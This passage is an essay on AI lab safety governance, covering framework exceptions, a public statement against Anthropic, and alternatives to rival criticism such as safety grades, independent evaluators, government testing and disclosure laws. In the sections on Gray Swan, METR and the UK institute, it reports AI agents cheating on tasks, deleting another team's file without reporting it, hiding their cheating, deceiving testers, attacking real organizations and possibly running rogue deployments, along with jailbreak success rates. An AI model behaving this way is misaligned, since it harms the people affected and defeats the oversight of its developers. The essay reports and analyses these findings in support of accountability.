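Silence also makes some of the labs' own promises harder to check, because the safeguards a lab promises may depend on how it judges its rivals. Under its April 2025 framework, OpenAI may weaken its safeguards against a kind of danger if it can "rigorously confirm" that another developer has released a model with High or Critical capabilities that pose the same danger "without instituting comparable safeguards".

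OpenAI attached conditions to this exception. It must conclude that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm and acknowledge the change publicly. It must also keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's and share information to support its claim that they are stronger.

Anthropic's October 2024 framework had a comparable exception. The company could lower its required safeguards if another developer passed a danger threshold without equivalent protections, but would then have to acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to act. Its February 2026 policy goes further, separating the safeguards Anthropic would adopt whatever others did from stronger ones it thinks the whole industry needs. Anthropic explained that if one careful lab paused alone, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". It promised to match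 or exceed competitors' safety efforts, and to delay development if its leaders thought both that it was ahead in the race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant.

After a close reading of the documents for Anthropic's stock offering, Mowshowitz (2026) concluded in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the company would let outside evaluators work inside it but would not slow down unless the rest of the industry did.

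Such exceptions have a reasonable argument behind them. If anyone can already get dangerous help from Birch's model, strict filters on Alder's protect people less, and Alder may lose customers to a less careful company. But to use the exception, Alder must first decide that Birch's safeguards are inadequate. It can see only some of them, and it saves money if it reaches that conclusion.

If Alder announces that it has relaxed its filters because "a competitor" has none, nobody can check the claim. If it names Birch and the missing filter, outsiders can test Birch's model and Birch can reply. OpenAI's conditions should lead to similar disclosure, since OpenAI would struggle to show that its safeguards were stronger than a competitor's without naming the competitor, but the conditions do not expressly require a name.

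If Anthropic's leaders decide that the company isn't far enough ahead to delay a model, they continue working. Outsiders could find that decision much harder to see than a weakened safeguard, which users may notice. Unless Anthropic publishes its reasons, the public can't tell whether it considered its rivals' safeguards carefully or at all.

Silence about rivals can also make the law harder to enforce. California requires large developers to follow the safety frameworks they publish. If a developer's framework allows weaker safeguards whenever a rival lacks comparable ones, the state can't determine whether the developer broke the law without learning what it concluded about the rival, and why. No lab is known to have publicly used such an exception.

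### "Not a safe AI company"

On November 18, 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, a group of scientists, legal scholars and technology figures published *The MisAnthropic Statement*, which concluded that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company". They accused the company of warning about recursive self-improvement (AI that builds better AI) while racing to achieve it first. They also wrote that Anthropic had used its reputation for safety to court investors, employees and the public while weakening its safety pledges and lobbying for "self-serving regulation".

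Dan Hendrycks's nonprofit, the Center for AI Safety, was the main organizer of the statement. On the day of publication, the center announced in a press release, *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026), that it had "joined a rare coalition" in signing. Six days later, in the center's newsletter, *AISN #86*, Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) credited it with leading the statement, which by then had more than 1,000 signatories. Someone who read only the press release might have thought the center was just one of many signatories.

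Hendrycks has ties to a competitor. Fortune (2024) reported that he began advising Musk on safety when Musk founded xAI in 2023, for $1 a year. He also agreed to advise Scale AI, a data company in which Meta later bought a 49 percent stake, for $12 a year. SCAI's *Dan Hendrycks* (2025), a contributor page for a conference in Singapore, still listed him as xAI's safety adviser, with no equity, in April 2025. He defended the company over Grok 4 that July. He signed the statement only as the center's director, and it is unclear whether he was still advising xAI when he signed.

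There are other links to xAI and Musk. The Center for AI Safety named Devin Kim, a former xAI leader, its president. Igor Babuschkin, who signed the statement, co-founded xAI but now runs another company. In 2015, Musk gave $10 million to the Future of Life Institute, whose two top leaders also signed the statement.

These ties are a reason to look more closely at the statement, but they don't show that anyone wrote it to help xAI. A $1 salary gives someone little reason to be loyal, and former employees can resent a company as easily as favor it. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers gave xAI a failing grade in July 2026. Tyler Johnston also signed, and The Midas Project, which he founded, had criticized xAI over its missed deadline in 2025.

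It isn't clear that hurting Anthropic would have helped Musk. He has attacked the company in public, but Anthropic has agreed to spend up to $120.5 billion on computing capacity from SpaceX, which now owns xAI, according to IBTimes UK's *'Misanthropic and Evil'* (2026). He would lose a very large customer if Anthropic failed.

The statement's website names roughly 90 people and lists none of them as a current employee of a frontier lab. The statement is therefore not rival criticism as defined here, unless Hendrycks was still advising xAI and advisers count as staff. The signatories include people who usually oppose each other. Constantin (2026), in *‘Not a safe AI company’*, found safety researchers alongside accelerationists, who want AI built as fast as possible. A single hidden interest is unlikely to explain all their signatures, but several may have had separate reasons to dislike Anthropic.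 Advocates of open models, for example, have long worried that the rules it supports would restrict them.

Readers can check some of the charges without trusting anyone's motives. Anthropic did drop its promise to pause unilaterally. Mowshowitz read its stock documents as making self-improving AI the core of its business plan and warning that Anthropic would lose to rivals without it. The claim about lobbying is partly a political judgment, since Anthropic also supported California's law on frontier models.

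The signatories acknowledged in their introduction that Anthropic's rivals are also racing toward superintelligence, and they singled out Anthropic because it presents itself as a safety company. Max Tegmark, who chairs the Future of Life Institute, went further and called it "the most guilty" of the AI companies on self-improvement (Future of Life Institute, *Leading figures condemn Anthropic for reckless race to recursive self-improvement*, 2026). Four months earlier, his institute's reviewers had given Anthropic the highest grade of any company. Both judgments could be right, because the grades cover many practices besides self-improvement, but an investor who read both would have had trouble deciding what to do.

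Anthropic is not known to have answered the statement directly. In October, in the exchange that Mowshowitz reproduced, Amodei had responded to similar charges from Nathan Calvin. Amodei described Anthropic's chip design team, enormous computing deals and spending on automated AI research as ordinary business that predated his call for a slower pace. That explains the timing of the spending but doesn't address the objection that Anthropic is still building what it warns about.

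The statement had no obvious effect on investors. One day after it was published, Anthropic raised more than $81 billion at a valuation of $1.5 trillion in the largest stock offering ever. The statement probably came too late to change many decisions.

The signatories did not discuss how well Anthropic tests its models or monitors the ones it uses internally. Engineers at OpenAI or Google DeepMind could have judged the published parts of that work, which might have strengthened or weakened the case against Anthropic.

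## What can take the place of criticism by rivals?

Independent testers, governments and advocacy groups can say most of what rivals might say about a released model, and they name companies more readily than rivals do. They have more difficulty judging what happens inside a lab. The outsiders who see the most there are invited in and accept limits on what they may publish, and none of the three companies with failing safety grades took part in these outsiders' broadest review. Some proposals would use rivals' expertise without relying on them to criticize each other publicly. The most promising would let lab staff write tests or report flaws while someone else publishes the results.

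### Grades and public tests

The Future of Life Institute names every company in its safety index and publishes the evidence behind the grades. For the July 2026 edition, it gathered public documents up to June 3 and sent each company 35 questions on subjects that companies seldom discuss, such as their ties to outside evaluators. Reviewers graded only the areas they knew well and decided individually how to weigh the evidence. The institute then averaged their grades, giving Anthropic a 2.66 on a scale where a C is 2.0 and a B is 3.0. No company got better than a D+ for existential safety, which includes plans for keeping control of far more capable AI.

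Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Z.ai answered the questions. Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek, Mistral and xAI did not. xAI had answered them for the previous edition, in which it got a D. A company can respond to a low grade by disclosing less. Mistral told Axios that the index penalizes open models, whose users can add their own safety controls. Axios noted that the institute has long campaigned on catastrophic risk and that several of its reviewers share its concerns.

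A bad grade does a company little harm beyond embarrassment. Max Tegmark said the index was "already having an impact in internal discussions" at the companies, and pointed out that more of them now answer the survey. This is weak evidence that the grades improve safety, because answering a survey doesn't make a model safer, and four leading labs weakened their promises to pause while the institute was publishing its grades.

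The startup Gray Swan tests the models themselves. Its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched on December 1, 2026, has reports on 78 named models and uses 17 benchmarks. In its test of safeguards against helping with biological weapons, a single jailbreak attempt succeeded 2.9 percent of the time against OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 6.2 percent of the time against Google's Gemini 4 Neon.

Another test, described in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026), measures how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks. Gray Swan runs each variant of the test's 25 scenarios five times. One agent, asked to free up space in shared storage, deleted a large file that another team was still using and did not report it. GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8 percent of runs, Grok 4.7 in 50.9 percent and Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8 percent.

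If OpenAI had published that ranking, many readers would have dismissed it. Gray Swan is easier to believe, although one of its founders, Zico Kolter, joined OpenAI's board in 2024. It keeps its test questions private so that developers can't train their models on them, but this also prevents outsiders from checking the questions. Gray Swan can't penalize anyone, but a business choosing an AI agent can act on a bad score immediately.

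### Reviewers inside the labs

METR has probably seen more of the labs' internal work than any competitor. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a pilot, begun in February 2026, in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR test their most capable internal models and read the models' raw reasoning. The companies also told METR how they used and monitored AI internally. According to its *Progress Report* (2026), METR concluded that AI agents inside AI companies plausibly had both the ability and the motive to start a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge. A rival could hardly have established this without that access.

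METR also criticizes individual companies. In a February 2026 report, Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from its models automating research and development. METR (2026) found the evidence inadequate. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey about how its staff used the model. METR thought the survey was too small and its questions too coarse to show much, and noticed that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a no. METR still agreed with Anthropic's conclusion, because later evidence, including METR's own tests, suggested the model couldn't do such work. METR expected Anthropic to revise the report, and published both its original review and an updated one so that readers could compare them.

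How freely METR can publish depends on its agreement with the company, and the terms at Anthropic varied during the autumn of 2026:

- In September, METR published a summary of its tests of Claude Opus 5.5, for which it had ten business days of access and no pay. Anthropic could review and edit the text.
- In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, disclosed that Anthropic could have vetoed their review. It did not, and they kept all their conclusions.
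- In November, Anthropic could remove confidential information, but METR could tell readers that it had done so and whether the missing evidence mattered.

The November terms applied to a study of whether AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), METR's team spent 11 weeks on the study and interviewed about 15 employees. The team estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, though other analyses of the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9 times. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's July models was low but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

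METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) disclosed that Anthropic had removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, so readers have to take much of the assessment on trust. Anthropic said it aimed to withhold information "that could accelerate other AI developers". Competition between labs therefore limits what independent reviewers can tell the public, as well as what rivals are willing to say.

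Three weeks earlier, in October, Anthropic had promised evaluators more access in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). It announced that a METR team was starting to get access like an employee's and would publish its risk assessments. Anthropic also wrote that evaluators should own no shares in the company they evaluate and should not depend on it financially. But evaluators still depend on the company for access, and Anthropic can decline to invite METR back if it publishes something damaging.

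The pilot also left out xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral, the companies with failing grades. The clearest criticism by rivals concerned xAI and DeepSeek, so invited reviewers and rivals have so far covered different companies, and more reviews at Anthropic won't show how xAI monitors its models.

### Government testers

The UK's AI Security Institute publishes unflattering results about the leading labs. In July 2026 it reported that all five frontier models it tested had cheated on cybersecurity tasks, and that most would not admit it when asked (Constantin, 2026, *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*). The next month, it disclosed that models from Anthropic and OpenAI had attacked "real people and organizations" during its tests (Muncaster, 2026, *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing*). *Anthropic and OpenAI AI agents showed signs of deception during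 safety tests* (Stokel-Walker) described both deception and unauthorized actions online. The institute was in effect also disclosing a problem with its own test environment, which makes its account more believable but shows that governments find these models hard to contain too.

The institute has no power to fine a lab or block a release. It gets early access to models through voluntary agreements, so a lab that disliked the publicity could end its agreement.

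Its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, has published less about American models. In late 2024, the center, then under an earlier name, and the British institute published tests of models from Anthropic and OpenAI. The center has since signed testing agreements with more US labs, but its best-known public report, from September 2025, was about DeepSeek. When testers used a common jailbreak, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94 percent of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for the American models in the study. The center gave the public more detail than Amodei had when he criticized DeepSeek. But the commerce secretary used the report to argue against relying on foreign AI, so readers have some reason to discount it, as they would a rival's criticism.

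The US government can also restrict models as well as publish reports. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, the Commerce Department ordered it suspended within days under export controls, according to the Future of Life Institute, and later restricted an OpenAI model in a similar way. The department cited national security. The public can learn from such an order that officials are worried about a model, but not whether the company tested it well.

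### What the law makes labs disclose

California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. The EU's legal duties come from its AI Act, and a developer can follow the code of practice to show that it complies. Meta refused to sign the code but must still comply with the Act.

| | California | New York | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status in December 2026 | In force | Starts January 2027 | In force; fines possible since August 2026 |
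| What the public gets | Safety framework and a report on each new frontier model | Much the same | Summaries, where necessary |
| Who receives incident reports | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services | EU AI Office |
| Deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
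| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3 percent of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |

Incident reporting could expose failures inside a company, which is one of the things rivals do worst. But California defines a critical safety incident narrowly, and most kinds involve death, injury or an actual catastrophe. The main exception is a model that deceives its developer to escape control, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that clearly raises the risk of catastrophe. An agent that breaks into another company's database might not qualify, so OpenAI and Anthropic may have had no duty to tell California about the break-ins of 2026.

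The public will not see the individual reports. California exempts them from its public records law, and from 2027 its emergency office will publish only a yearly summary without companies' names. Investors and customers therefore won't learn which lab had an accident, though regulators may learn a lot from this system. The law also lets anyone report an incident to the office, so an engineer at one lab could report a competitor without saying anything in public.

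California gives special whistleblower protection to employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. They can report a serious danger to the authorities even if nobody has broken the law, and large developers must give them an anonymous way to report it internally. Someone who, like Jacob Coxon, trains models but has no safety duties would probably have to rely on the state's general whistleblower law, which protects reports of lawbreaking. In Europe, people who report breaches of the AI Act have had legal protection from retaliation since August 2026, and the AI Office accepts anonymous reports.

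As of early December 2026, no company is known to have paid a fine under California's SB 53 or the EU's rules for general-purpose models. The most prominent accusation under SB 53 came from The Midas Project, which alleged in February that OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards its own framework required. OpenAI replied that the framework's wording was ambiguous and that it had meant those safeguards only for models that could also work on their own for long periods. California's attorney general, who alone can enforce the law, has not publicly settled the question. Engineers at other labs could have given an informed opinion on which reading made sense, but none is known to have done so.

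The federal government has not replaced these state laws. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, but an executive order can't repeal them, and Congress does not appear to have overridden them. The White House also pressured Utah legislator Doug Fiefia to drop an AI transparency bill. In September 2026 several companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence and, according to Anthropic, pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators. The pledge is voluntary, so it is no substitute for a law requiring companies to give these reviewers access.

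### A letter to SpaceX's investors

Advocacy groups have also tried to make poor safety practices a financial problem. In May 2026, shortly before SpaceX sold shares to the public, Guidelight AI Standards and other nonprofits warned investors about "unpriced risks" from its AI business, xAI. Two former OpenAI employees, Steven Adler and Page Hedley, founded Guidelight to set common benchmarks for AI safety and publish assessments that non-experts can understand. Hedley told WIRED that xAI had the worst safety practices of the frontier developers "nearly across the board".

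The letter's signatories cited a report in *The Washington Post* that only two or three people at xAI were working on safety in January. They also cited Grok's sexualized images of women and children, over which at least 37 US attorneys general had written to the company. They asked SpaceX to disclose whether xAI would keep developing frontier models, which was unclear because SpaceX had agreed to sell much of its computing capacity to Anthropic. If so, they wanted xAI to publish a safety and governance plan. They acknowledged that xAI had improved in some respects, such as by letting the government test more of its models before release.

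SpaceX and xAI did not immediately reply to WIRED. SpaceX listed its shares on June 12 and raised $75 billion, the full amount it reportedly wanted. Four days later, the shareholder group SOC Investment Group complained to the Securities and Exchange Commission that SpaceX had left out important details about xAI, including the departure of its co-founders, according to Bloomberg Government's *SpaceX IPO Filing Draws Investor Scrutiny Over xAI Omissions* (2026).

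The letter had no obvious effect on the sale. Shareholders who lose money after a safety failure could later cite the letter as evidence that SpaceX knew of the risk and chose not to disclose it. Adler and Hedley had the kind of expertise rivals have, but no competing product to sell. However, both had left OpenAI by 2024, and their knowledge of a frontier lab's daily work will go out of date.

### Regular tests of each other's models

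OpenAI's Wojciech Zaremba has argued for more tests like the ones OpenAI and Anthropic ran on each other's models in 2025. If every large lab tested the others' models and published the results on a fixed date each year, each would have to report on its rivals, and nobody could accuse a lab of timing its criticism for advantage.

The strongest objection is that the labs would still be in charge. They could refuse to take part, limit access or describe serious findings in mild language. A better arrangement might use the labs' expertise without letting them judge the results. Each lab would write some of the test questions, and a neutral tester such as Gray Swan or the UK institute would run them all on every lab's models and publish the scores. A lab might choose questions that its own models handle well, but its rivals could do the same, and readers could compare each model's scores on its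 own developer's questions with its scores on the other labs' questions.

### A shared system for reporting flaws

Longpre, Klyman, Appel and colleagues (2025), in *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, proposed a common system for reporting flaws in any developer's model. It has three parts:

1. Anyone who finds a flaw fills in a standard report, which explains how to reproduce it and which systems it may affect.
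2. Developers set up programs to receive these reports, and promise not to sue or ban people who test their models in good faith and follow agreed rules.
3. A central body passes each report to every developer whose model may share the flaw.

A researcher at a lab could use this system without publicly attacking a competitor. The promise not to ban testers would also help, because a lab can currently close the account of a rival that tests its model. The Frontier Model Forum already shares warnings about flaws, but only among its members. This system would include university researchers and smaller developers.

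A central body for reporting flaws might receive more reports than it could handle, though. People disagree about what counts as a flaw in a chatbot. A frank answer about drugs may seem dangerous to one user and useful to another. AI also makes it easy to write plausible but worthless reports. The maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, stopped paying for bug reports in early 2026 because so many were AI-generated junk. A central body would need enough expert staff to reject most reports quickly, and labs would probably have to help pay for that staff.

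Even if the system were well run, people could use it to report faults in models but not faults in companies, such as night staff at Alder ignoring alarms.

### An inspection body

Outside inspections could find faults in a lab's safety practices. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic already plan a standards organization that would accredit auditors. *Frontier AI models are already misbehaving*, an article by advocates of AI regulation, goes further and calls on Congress to require regular outside assessments of whole companies. It compares this to how the United States gave nuclear inspectors access to plants and their confidential information before a serious reactor accident forced it to.

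Ajeya Cotra makes the strongest objection in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026). She thinks outside reviewers have a valuable role but worries that people who talk about auditing AI companies are "putting the cart before the horse". No settled methods exist for measuring whether an AI system might try to escape human control, and a model that does well on alignment tests may only have learned to pass them. Nuclear inspectors, by contrast, know fairly well what a safe plant looks like. An AI inspector could certify that a company had followed procedures that don't work.

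Her objection is strong against any certificate that a model is safe, but weaker against inspections of how a company is run. An inspector doesn't need a mature science of alignment to check whether someone answers alarms at night, whether that person can stop a test, or whether the company can detect a stolen copy of its model. Before the Hugging Face breach, for example, an inspector could have asked OpenAI who had the authority to stop a test and what would lead them to stop one.

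Cotra wants evidence about risk to be public so that outsiders can develop better standards, but nuclear plants are candid with INPO's inspectors partly because INPO keeps their grades secret. An AI inspection body could compromise by publishing its findings about alarms, staffing and authority under each company's name while keeping training methods confidential. It would also need inspectors whom the companies would accept. Anthropic removed evidence from METR's report for fear of helping competitors, so it would be unlikely to welcome an OpenAI engineer for two weeks. People who recently left a lab and agreed not to return to a frontier lab for a year or two might be more acceptable.

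### A complaints panel

Britain's medicines industry has a panel that hears complaints about how medicines are promoted. Nobody appears to have published a detailed plan for a similar panel on frontier labs' safety practices. Guidelight's plans come closest, because a panel would need the kind of common benchmarks that Adler and Hedley want to write. A panel would have suited the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex well, because it could have heard both The Midas Project and OpenAI and published a reasoned decision.

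The most serious objection to a complaints panel is that it can rule only on complaints it receives. A lab that won't criticize a rival in an interview may be no more willing to file a formal complaint, especially if the rival can file one back. British drug companies have such a panel but seldom use it against each other.

The panel should therefore accept complaints from anyone, including anonymous employees and groups like The Midas Project, and pay engineers from uninvolved labs to advise it. An engineer who would never post about a competitor might answer a panel's written question about whether a test was adequate. The panel would also need a regulator's backing, since the companies with the worst grades are the least likely to volunteer. California could provide some of this without a new law if its attorney general used the panel's rulings to decide which frameworks to investigate.
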